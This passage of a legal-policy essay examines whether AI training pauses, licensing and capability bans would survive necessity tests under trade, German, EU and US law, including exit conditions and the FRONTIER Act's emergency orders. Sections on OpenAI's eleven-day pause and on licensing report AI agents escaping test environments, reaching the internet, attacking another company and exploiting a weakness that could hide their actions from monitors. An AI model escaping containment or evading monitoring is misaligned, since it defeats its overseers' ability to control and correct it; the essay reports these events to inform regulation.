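- Model B has passed its tests, but the office is waiting for parliament to adopt stricter ones.
- Model C meets every requirement, but the minister will not sign the licence.

The delay for model A is probably justified, because the office needs the answers to decide whether the model meets the existing requirements. The other two delays are just as long but probably undue. If the office says that it does not yet trust its evaluations, the panel's reasoning suggests that it should refuse the licence or attach conditions. Either would give the developer a decision to challenge, with reasons that a court could examine.

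The dispute over Article 5.7 also has a parallel in AI. Suppose the office licenses a model after a test of hacking ability, and researchers then discover that the test scored working attacks as failures. Under the panel's approach, the completed assessment would count against a provisional ban. The Appellate Body's later approach would allow a ban while the office repaired the test. That approach suits AI much better, because researchers keep finding faults in the tests.

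### Which trade rules would reach AI?

The SPS Agreement covers risks from pests and diseases, and from additives, contaminants and toxins in food or animal feed. Almost all AI restrictions would fall outside it. Other WTO rules could apply if a restriction affected foreign goods or services.

| Rule | AI measure it might cover | Necessity test |
|---|---|---|
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), Article XX(b) | Import ban on robots or other goods that contain a covered model | Necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health |
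| Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), Article 2.2 | Compulsory technical requirements for those goods | No more trade-restrictive than necessary for a legitimate aim, given the risks if the aim is not achieved |
| General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), Article XIV | Ban on foreign models that customers use over the internet | Necessary to protect life or health, or to maintain public order against a serious threat |
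| GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV *bis* | Restrictions for national security | In listed situations, what the government itself considers necessary |

GATS would probably matter most, since people mainly use frontier models online. Its market-access rule binds a country only in the sectors it has agreed to open. In *US – Gambling*, the Appellate Body treated a complete ban on remote supply in such a sector as a quota of zero, so the United States had to defend its ban under Article XIV. Many countries have made commitments to open their markets for computer services, but no panel is known to have decided whether those commitments cover access to an AI model. It is also unclear whether downloaded model weights are a good or a service.

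None of these rules requires a formal risk assessment like the one in Article 5.1. A government that knew equally little about both dangers could therefore find it easier to defend a ban on a foreign AI model than a ban on foreign maize, though it would still have to show that the ban was necessary.

The security exceptions give governments the most freedom, but they do not cover every danger a government calls a security threat. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel held that it could decide for itself whether an "emergency in international relations" existed. A fear that a company might lose control of its own model does not obviously qualify as such an emergency.

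A licensing office governed by other WTO rules instead of the SPS Agreement still could not delay indefinitely. Article 5.2 of the TBT Agreement requires governments to complete their checks on whether goods meet technical requirements "as expeditiously as possible". If a country has opened a service sector, Article VI:3 of GATS requires its authorities to tell applicants in that sector their decision within a reasonable period. A later panel could use the reasoning on undue delay from *EC – Biotech*, but it would not have to.

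A pause that treated foreign and domestic AI models alike would be hard to challenge as discrimination. Argentina claimed that the EU treated imported GM crops worse than conventional European ones. The panel rejected the claim because Argentina had not shown that the difference was due to the crops' foreign origin rather than to concern about the safety of GM crops.

An international agreement on AI might give less protection at the WTO than its members expect. The EU relied on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty that allows importing countries to be cautious about GM organisms. The panel held that it had to take another treaty into account only if the treaty bound every WTO member, which very few do. It could consult other treaties to establish what a word means, much as it would a dictionary. The panel reasoned that a country's trade obligations should not be reinterpreted through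 a treaty it had chosen not to join. If a group of countries agreed to pause AI development and block new models from elsewhere, a country outside the group could still bring a complaint.

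## Must a pause be temporary, and what should end it?

A pause can be long and still lawful, but a legislature that justified it by uncertainty must keep checking whether it is still necessary. The condition for ending a pause matters as much as its length, because a pause that lasts until new rules are adopted, as Europe's GMO moratorium did, can continue for as long as the rule-makers take.

### What new evidence does to necessity

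In the earlier forecasts, licensing had a 60 per cent chance of reaching the legislature's safety target and a pause had a 70 per cent chance. Suppose that the regulator uses the pause to try out licensing on small models with planted abilities. If licensing is good enough to reach the target, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing this trial, and if it isn't, it still has a 20 per cent chance of passing by luck. The probability that licensing works, given that it passed, is then

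(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87.

A court that wanted to be 75 per cent sure that an alternative works would now accept licensing, and the pause would no longer be necessary. If licensing failed the trial, the probability that it works would fall to about 16 per cent. Either result would remove the original justification for the pause, which was doubt about licensing. After a failed trial, however, the government could defend the pause with evidence that licensing fails, which is a much better reason.

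A time limit helps because it requires someone to review the evidence by a known date. But the limit should leave enough time to produce that evidence, and a six-week pause would probably end before a trial like this one was finished.

### The German duty to monitor and correct

German constitutional law requires parliament to watch how a law works and to correct it if its assumptions fail. In *Kalkar*, the 1978 case on nuclear licensing, the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament may have to reconsider a decision if unforeseeable developments have seriously undermined its basis.

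The court seldom finds a breach of this duty. In 1981, it rejected a complaint by residents near Düsseldorf airport that parliament had not improved their protection as air traffic increased. The court said it would step in only if a law had clearly become indefensible and parliament had still done nothing, or had corrected it in a plainly mistaken way.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has been stricter about collecting data. In its second abortion judgment, in 1993, the court required parliament to check whether a new counselling-based system protected unborn life. Parliament could not do that without reliable figures, so the court struck down the part of the law that had abolished the official abortion statistics. By analogy, a parliament that paused AI training could not also close the office that measures what models can do.

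A year later, the court upheld criminal penalties for cannabis, although experts disagreed about how dangerous the drug was and whether punishment helped. It told parliament to monitor the law's effects and experience in other countries. Germany legalised the possession of small amounts in 2024, thirty years after the judgment. A duty to monitor can make the state gather evidence, but it rarely forces the state to act on it by a particular date, so it is a weak protection for a developer that needs to know when it can start training again.

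EU law similarly requires the EU institutions to amend the rules if new information shows that less restrictive measures can contain a risk. The European Court of Justice tied this duty to necessity in *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* (2006), a case about slaughtering cattle to control mad cow disease.

### Provisional and short are different things

A measure is provisional if its justification depends on evidence that may change, so a provisional measure can last a long time. The European Commission's 2000 Communication ties the length of a precautionary measure to the state of scientific knowledge instead of a fixed period. Article 5.7 of the WTO's agreement on health measures requires review within a reasonable time but sets no maximum duration.

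A provisional measure can therefore last a very long time. In 2003, the EU provisionally banned five growth hormones for cattle while it looked for more complete scientific information, and the ban was still in place more than twenty years later. A three-month halt to AI training would not be provisional in this sense if it ended on schedule regardless of what anyone discovered.

A developer may be able to survive a short pause and plan around it. A provisional pause of unknown length can be worse for a small company than a fixed pause of a year, because investors cannot tell how much money the company needs to survive. Courts should count that uncertainty as part of the burden. But they should not reject a measure only because it has lasted for years, since some questions about advanced AI may take years to answer.

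### Four kinds of exit condition

A pause can end on a date, when an event happens, when the evidence meets a standard, or when an institution is ready.

| Exit condition | Who controls it | Who has to act when the time comes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The legislature, when it writes the law | Supporters of the pause, who must win a renewal | It arrives before the evidence does, or renewal becomes routine |
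| Event | Whoever can bring the event about | Opponents of the pause, who need the event to happen | The event never happens, or happens without making anyone safer |
| Evidential standard | Whoever judges the evidence | Usually developers, who must show that the standard is met | The standard is vague or impossible to meet, or the judge has an interest in the result |
| Readiness of an institution | The government that funds and staffs it | The government, while developers wait | The institution is never ready, or declares itself ready with empty rules |

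#### A date

An expiry date favours the developer because the pause ends unless someone acts to extend it. It works best if the law also requires evidence before that date. Scotland's minimum alcohol price, which the courts reviewed in *Scotch Whisky*, was due to lapse after six years, and the law required ministers to report on its effects after five. Public Health Scotland estimated in 2023 that the policy had reduced deaths caused wholly by alcohol by 13.4 per cent. In 2024 the Scottish Parliament voted to keep the minimum price and raise it from 50 to 65 pence a unit.

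The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy on similar lines. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent framework within 360 days and update it at least once a year, giving Congress about six years of updates to consider. The same arrangement would suit a pause, though seven years would be a very long first period.

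#### An event

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres, rather than AI training, "until legislation is enacted" that protects the public from the dangers of AI. According to the summary on congress.wiki, that legislation would have to include federal safety reviews of AI, protections for workers, environmental safeguards and community approval.

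Only Congress could end this moratorium, and a builder could do nothing to satisfy the condition. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators could prolong the moratorium by blocking the required laws. Those laws also cover loosely connected subjects. If Congress passed an excellent AI safety law but could not agree on workers' rights, construction would remain illegal even though the safety reason for the moratorium had gone. A court applying a necessity test would want the moratorium to end with an event more closely related to the danger.

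#### An evidential standard

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

The first condition fits a necessity test fairly well, because it concerns the danger itself. But the statement is a short appeal and does not specify who decides when a consensus exists. If the standard required near-unanimity, a few dissenting scientists could keep the prohibition in force despite strong evidence of safety. The condition may also be circular, since scientists might need to experiment with systems close to superintelligence before they could agree that it was safe. A statute would have to allow some of those experiments under supervision, or the condition could be impossible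 to meet.

Requiring public support to lift a ban makes more sense as part of the political decision about how much risk to accept than as a test of whether the ban is still necessary. Opinion polls don't show whether licensing would work as well as a prohibition, and a right that lasted only while the majority approved would not protect much. A legislature could meet the requirement through an ordinary vote to lift the ban.

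The permanent ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no exit condition. Even some of its supporters describe a more limited need. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said a ban would be an improvement "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Congress could repeal the ban, but opponents would need a majority in both chambers and the President's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

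#### The readiness of an institution

The development pause in the same bill would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready, but descriptions of this condition differ. In the early summary by Sanders and Casar, the new body has to be "up and running" and must have established clear rules and processes for reviewing models. As The Standard describes the House bill, the department has to be fully staffed and must have established the required safety rules.

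A department can be up and running with a third of its posts empty, but it would not be fully staffed. Large public bodies nearly always have vacancies, so if a court read "fully staffed" literally, one resignation could prolong the pause. The government should define the term, for example as having a confirmed secretary and a stated number of qualified evaluators.

The condition also gives the government control over when the pause ends. Congress would set the department's budget, and the President would choose whom to appoint. The President could prolong the pause by delaying appointments, or hasten its end by quickly staffing the department with people who favoured weak rules. Developers could not influence the funding or the appointments, however safe their models were.

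Giving the government time to prepare is still a sensible reason for a first pause, as long as it has a deadline for recruiting. A two-year limit, renewable only if the department explained what it had done and what was still missing, would remove much of the danger that slow preparation keeps extending the pause.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, combines a date with an evidential standard and applies to one developer at a time. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. General uncertainty about what future models might do would not be enough.

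An order can cover all of the developer's work on the model or only part of it. It can apply only to certain users or purposes, or only while specified safeguards are missing. The Secretary could therefore forbid a company from running a model's agents without outside monitoring, while leaving its other work on the model unrestricted. The section does not expressly require the Secretary to start with the narrowest order that would work.

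#### From provisional to final

The process normally begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of the risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary must notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem after the order is issued.

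The deadlines fit together tightly. This is the longest that the first two orders could last:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for a decision, if the developer made its request on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
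| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can shorten this by asking for a hearing on the first day, because the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision if that comes before day 45. The Secretary can issue another provisional order against the same activity only if the facts are materially different.

A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The section does not limit the number of renewals, so a halt could last more than a year if the Secretary renewed the final order three times.

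#### Who has to persuade whom

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must give the developer the information behind it. These requirements help the developer, but the Secretary can choose the hearing officer, and the section provides this hearing only for provisional orders. A developer that objects to the third renewal has to apply for rescission or go to court.

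A court could not normally review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. If the provisional order lapsed first, a developer without a constitutional claim might never get a ruling on whether the order was lawful. The federal district court in Washington could set aside a final order that was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case.

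This standard is lenient, but an agency can still fail it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against a federal agency that had withdrawn a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags. The agency had decided that the belts might not work, but had not considered requiring airbags alone. A developer could make the same argument against a Secretary who stopped all work on a model without considering an obvious restriction on one dangerous use. The court would ask whether the Secretary had considered that option and given sensible reasons for rejecting it, but would not decide for itself whether the option was equally effective.

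#### What happens if the developer has a fix?

Every order must state the criteria for rescinding it. If the developer could remove the danger by taking corrective action, the order must describe that action. An order can be issued even if no such action has been identified or is available.

The text lets the Secretary stop a dangerous model before anyone knows how to make it safe. This is reasonable, since waiting for a solution could leave people exposed to the danger. But the text does not tell the Secretary to ignore a solution that exists, so an available fix could still prevent an order.

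Other clauses, however, protect the developer. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem before the provisional order. The Secretary must also rescind an order, in whole or in part, once the order's criteria are met or the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order. A developer can apply for rescission and must get an answer within 14 days.

This postpones much of the necessity test. Suppose agents can escape from a company's test environment and nobody knows how. The Secretary can halt the tests without first considering whether a repair would be enough. If engineers find the fault five days later and the repair removes the danger, the Secretary must let the tests resume. The company might still wait until day 19 for an answer to its application, but not until day 45.

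A German court would probably accept that sequence, because an unknown repair is not a milder alternative that clearly works as well. It would be more troubled if a Secretary knew about a complete repair and imposed a full halt anyway. Such a halt should not last long, because any part of an order that is no longer needed to avert the danger must be rescinded.

The Act would make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from a halt with no deadline under an older, vaguer law. It would also make the section's weak points, particularly the renewals without a hearing, matter more.

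### How earlier pauses ended

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could create bacteria that resist antibiotics, make toxins or carry genes from tumour viruses. The postponement was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them.

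At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed that most recombinant DNA work could go ahead if laboratories matched their containment to the risk, but they continued to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested the danger was smaller than feared.

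The pause ended because its supporters had agreed on a less restrictive measure, and most researchers did not have to wait for the final guidelines. That makes it a good model for a pause meant to lead to licensing. But containment was easier to specify for bacteria than it may be for AI, and few of the scientists had a product waiting for release.

The American pause on gain-of-function funding took longer to end. In October 2014, the government stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and commissioned a study of the risks and benefits. The pause affected 21 projects, but the NIH later allowed ten of them to continue. A federal advisory board made its final recommendations in May 2016, but the pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review process.

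Half of the 38 months therefore came after the advisers had reported. The government could say that it lacked evidence during the first half, but after that it was waiting for its own decision. A court reviewing an AI pause should separate these two kinds of delay, because the second is much harder to blame on uncertainty. The exceptions also suggest that officials could assess some projects individually while the general pause continued.

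#### OpenAI's eleven days

Companies have also promised to pause voluntarily if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. The Office of Sen. Sanders quotes earlier statements in which Meta said it would "stop development", OpenAI said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic said it would pause scaling or delay new models. Each company would decide for itself when its safeguards had fallen behind and when they had caught up.

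OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research environments during the pause. They found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it repaired these weaknesses, improved its monitoring, and found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors noticing.

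This condition for ending the pause depended on evidence, and it produced useful work. A pause with a narrow purpose can evidently be short. But OpenAI chose the test, judged the result and gained from restarting. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed.

A day before that disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A developer could cite the September pause as proof that companies can stop and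 restart responsibly, but a legislature could fairly answer that outsiders should check the repairs before the restart.

### Do temporary measures become permanent?

Developers have good reason to worry that a temporary pause will outlast its justification. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and the pause lasted a year. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 permanent in 2006. Officials may fear being blamed for lifting a restriction, and an agency's budget may depend on it.

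Other measures did end. The German pandemic restrictions expired on schedule, and lighter rules replaced the pauses on recombinant DNA research and gain-of-function funding. A handful of cases cannot show how often temporary measures become permanent, and keeping some of those that did may have been justified.

Surveillance affects many people, often without their knowledge, whereas a training pause would stop a few very rich companies that would lobby against it every day. A pause might therefore be more likely to end too early than too late. Start-ups and university groups would have less influence, and a government might satisfy the large companies with exemptions while the pause continued for everyone else.

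The best answer to the objection is to make renewal harder each time. For a first renewal, the government might need to show only that the uncertainty remains and that it has begun to test alternatives. For a second, it might have to publish the results of those tests. German courts already take a similar view of uncertain forecasts. Courts should also consider how long a pause is likely to last given its exit condition. A "temporary" pause that only a fully staffed department can end should require stronger justification than one that expires in a year.

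### Do expiry dates reward waiting?

The opposite worry is that a developer who knows when a pause will end will wait it out. During a two-year pause, a company could buy chips, collect data and plan its next model. If its computing capacity doubled every year, its first training run afterwards could be four times as large as the one it gave up. The public would gain two years but then face a bigger jump in AI capability, perhaps without better safeguards.

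Waiting can also be cheaper than fixing a problem. Suppose a halt costs a developer $1 million a day and a $150 million repair would end it at once. If the order is certain to lapse after 90 days, waiting costs $90 million and the developer will not make the repair. Now suppose the government renews the order for another 90 days with probability *q* each time it expires. The expected length of the halt is then 90/(1 − *q*) days. At *q* = 0.5, that is 180 days, so waiting costs $180 million on average and the repair is cheaper.

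The possibility of renewal gives developers a reason to cooperate if they can also end the halt early. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act allows both renewal and early ending. A general pause with a fixed end date has neither feature, and even a pause that lasts until a department is ready doesn't reward a developer for making its own systems safer.

A legislature could improve a general pause by letting a developer resume before the end date if an independent evaluator confirmed that the developer had met published conditions. A developer that refused to take part in trials would have to wait until that date. If nobody could yet write conditions that an evaluator could check, the legislature would have a reason to keep the end date and use the time to work on them.

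## Would licensing, capability limits or a pause pass the test?

A pause that lets a developer resume once an outside evaluator has approved its safeguards works much like a licence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a pause, licensing and a permanent capability ban. A court would still review each part separately, because it can strike one down and leave the others in force.

Suppose the EU adopted licensing, capability limits and a pause to prevent mass deaths from a model that helps someone build a weapon, or from one that its developer cannot control. EU judges would overturn the legislature's forecasts only for manifest error, so they could uphold a measure that rests on weaker evidence than it should.

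### Licensing before training or release

In the United States, a power company needs one permit to build a nuclear reactor and a separate licence to run it. Mark and Scher use this system as a template for AI, along with the approval of aircraft designs and new medicines. The nuclear system seems the best fit because an authority could license an AI model once before training and again before release.

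Licensing is suitable if the authority would stop or correct at least some dangerous models, which is likely even with poor tests. Mark and Scher fear that rule-making would be slow. This would make licensing less useful, because if the authority needed a year to approve each new test, its tests would lag a year behind new dangers. But licensing would still pass this stage.

#### When do other approaches appear inadequate?

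Anderljung and colleagues set a condition for licensing that resembles the necessity test. They would license only the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests that large-scale harm is possible and other approaches appear inadequate. In 2023, they thought that licensing the models available then might burden developers more than the risks justified. They describe two lighter approaches: voluntary standards, and binding standards enforced by an authority that can fine companies.

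The evidence that large-scale harm is possible is stronger now than in 2023. OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. The damage was far from large-scale, but the condition requires only that such harm be possible.

That attack is also good evidence that voluntary standards are not enough, because the companies' promises to stop if their safeguards fell behind did not prevent it. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has himself warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

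Binding standards with fines have hardly any track record. Experience could show that they are inadequate in different ways. If a developer followed an audited safety framework and its agents still escaped, somebody should probably have examined the model itself before the test. If a developer broke the rules, paid the fine and carried on, the fines were too low, which is a reason to raise them before turning to licences.

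A legislature does not have to wait for such a record when the harm would be irreversible, because a fine imposed after mass deaths cannot undo them, however large. Mark and Scher note that the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and they doubt that society could recover from a comparable failure with an AI system more intelligent than people.

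That argument rules out fines, but not every alternative to licensing. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government step in before any harm occurs. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, explains that a licensed verifier would report every six months on whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate. If reports were due in January and July, a developer could finish training a model in February and release it in March without anyone having to approve it first. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend the model if someone noticed an imminent danger. Licensing each model would require approval before release, so it protects better in at least one respect and passes the necessity stage.

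#### Training or release?

A release licence is a lighter restriction than a training licence, but it misses some of the danger. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can steal a model before release, that developers use models internally and let outside workers test them, and that some models are never meant for release. They suggest that a training licence could require security against theft, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each training run.

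An inspector can check such conditions without knowing what the model will be able to do. American law already regulates some dangerous research this way. Laboratories that hold certain pathogens must register, follow handling rules and accept inspections.

At the balancing stage, it helps that any careful company can get a licence, but the penalties need more thought. According to Congress.wiki, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the 2025 Senate bill, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they had complied with a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Ninety days of fines at that minimum would total $90 million, which is less than 2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $5 billion but three times the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $30 million. A fine that rose with revenue would deter both companies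 without destroying the smaller one.

Requiring a licence for the largest training runs would therefore probably pass, provided the authority decides on applications within a reasonable time. Requiring a licence for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would be harder to defend, because the legislature would need evidence that models near that threshold could cause large-scale harm.

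### A permanent ban on stated capabilities

A ban on a dangerous ability is clearly suitable and can leave the rest of AI development alone, but its weak point is usually how it defines that ability.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, from Scripps News, reports Representative Casar as saying that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid "AI building AI". Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models already write most of the code at major AI companies. Read literally, Casar's phrase would cover tools that engineers use every day. A narrower rule could forbid a model from designing and training its successor without a person's approval at each step.

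The ban on helping to design weapons has the same problem, because any model that can answer chemistry questions helps a little. A better starting point is Anderljung and colleagues' description of a model that would allow a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon. They specify who gets the help and what that person could then do, so researchers could test whether a model fits the description.

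According to CongressDocket, the Senate's 2025 bill refers to both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance when describing superintelligence. A law that required both would not cover a chatbot that beats people at many tasks but cannot act for long on its own.

#### Can anyone measure an ability before it exists?

A developer could break a capability ban without knowing it, because nobody can test for an ability until training has produced it. The legislature therefore needs to base the limit on something developers can measure earlier.

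OpenAI has suggested one such measure. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to set common thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ* to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*).

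A lower number is better, and a model that predicted every piece with certainty would score 1.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that developers split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give a phrase a probability of 1/16. If the first treats it as two pieces with a probability of 1/4 each, its perplexity per piece is 4. If the second treats it as one piece, its perplexity is 16, although the two predicted the phrase equally well. A regulator could solve this by giving every developer the same text and measuring performance per character.

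Other problems would remain. Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. And perplexity measures general ability, so it is a poor guide to whether a model can design a virus. A regulator could use it to decide when to look more closely at a model, but it would not work as the definition of a crime.

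Testing during training is more promising. A developer could save a copy of the model at intervals, test each copy, and stop well below the legal limit. If the scores on a weapons test rose from 10 to 18 to 30 per cent and the limit was 50, the developer should ask the regulator before continuing. An ability could still appear suddenly between two tests, as Anderljung and colleagues warn. The law should therefore punish developers who skip the tests or ignore the results, rather than those who stop when a test shows that the model has unexpectedly passed the limit. The ban bill seems to do something similar, since Tom's Guide describes its prison sentences as a penalty for reckless violations.

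#### Limits that can move

A permanent ban also has less restrictive alternatives. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improve, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Such a rule could at first forbid the same systems as a permanent ban, but it would burden developers less because they could later gain permission to build them.

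The permanent ban would still pass a strict necessity test, since someone might approve an inadequate safeguard. At the balancing stage, the legislature would have to explain why no future evidence of safety could be good enough. According to InfoCom, the proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do, so a developer that relied on it in court would have to supply those details.

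Amodei has proposed a lighter alternative to the ban on AI building AI. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build a more capable one. That would allow at most four new generations a year with the longer wait, or six with the shorter one. The rule would not limit how much each generation speeds up research, so if each one doubled the pace, the pace could rise 16-fold or 64-fold in a year.

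A waiting period would therefore not prevent runaway progress as reliably as a ban. But if the legislature's aim is to let people examine each generation before it helps to build the next, a 90-day wait might be enough, which would make the ban unnecessary. That depends on whether evaluators can finish in that time, which a regulator could find out by trying the waiting period.

#### Could a narrow ban replace a pause?

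A ban on models that let a non-expert make a biological weapon would leave nearly all training untouched, so it would burden most developers much less than a pause. If testing during training works, the ban might protect against that danger about as well as a pause. It would not address the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, so a developer that challenged a pause would also have to propose containment rules.

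The narrow ban could burden a few people more, because it is permanent. Scientists who design vaccines may need a model that can analyze how viruses become dangerous. Exempting licensed laboratories would solve most of that problem.

The burden on the developer also depends on the remedy. Under the early summary by Sanders and Casar, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of superintelligence. According to Tom's Guide, the agency could also order a system disconnected from the internet or modified. Removing one ability leaves the developer with a useful model, so the agency should try that before destroying the model, unless the ability would be easy to restore.

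A ban on clearly defined help with weapons would pass every stage. A ban on every system that can "deceive humans" would probably fail at necessity, because a narrower definition with an exemption for supervised research would protect the public just as well. The ban on superintelligence could pass if it covered only systems far beyond current products, but having no way to lift it would count heavily against it at the balancing stage.

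### The public case for and against a pause

Supporters of a pause include people who build AI. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who backs the ban bill, said an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Associated Press. In 2023, before the bill, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called for a pause of at least six months, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

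Pause advocates' best argument is that nobody has to decide during a pause whether a particular model is dangerous. Licensing requires that decision, and a faulty test leads directly to the wrong one. If the harm could be permanent, it makes sense not to rely on a test until researchers know how often it fails, although a pause only postpones that reliance.

Amodei is the most useful opponent of a pause because he takes the danger seriously. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower development. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that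 authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last point.

These claims come from the head of a company whose AI development a pause would stop, so a court would look for evidence to support them. The third is the weakest because it assumes an answer to the main question in dispute.

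On 14 September, President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Eight days later, he told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution, Scripps News reports. Neither statement includes evidence a court could examine. Both also fit poorly with his own Executive Order 14409, which includes measures on national security risks, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

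Opponents' better argument is that nobody has tried the lighter measures. King notes that the federal government currently requires no oversight of frontier AI. Congress therefore cannot say that audits and targeted orders have failed. Supporters can answer that these measures would not be ready on the first day either, because the government would first have to license the verifiers. That is true, but the delay depends partly on funding. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the government's own AI testing centre, but the current bill leaves that out.

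#### How far apart are the two sides?

Gupta reports that Amodei, in his second essay, wants a law to prevent companies from training more capable systems unless they meet matching safety standards. If no company met the standards, the law would have the same effect as a pause, except that each developer could resume training as soon as it qualified.

Neither side has welcomed the proposal. Casar replied that "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and safety experts said Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

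Some opponents of a pause object mainly to pausing alone. Sanders's office quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that the race "is the product of choices". That is a reason to seek an agreement, but it doesn't show that other countries would follow a country that paused first.

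### Is the pause necessary?

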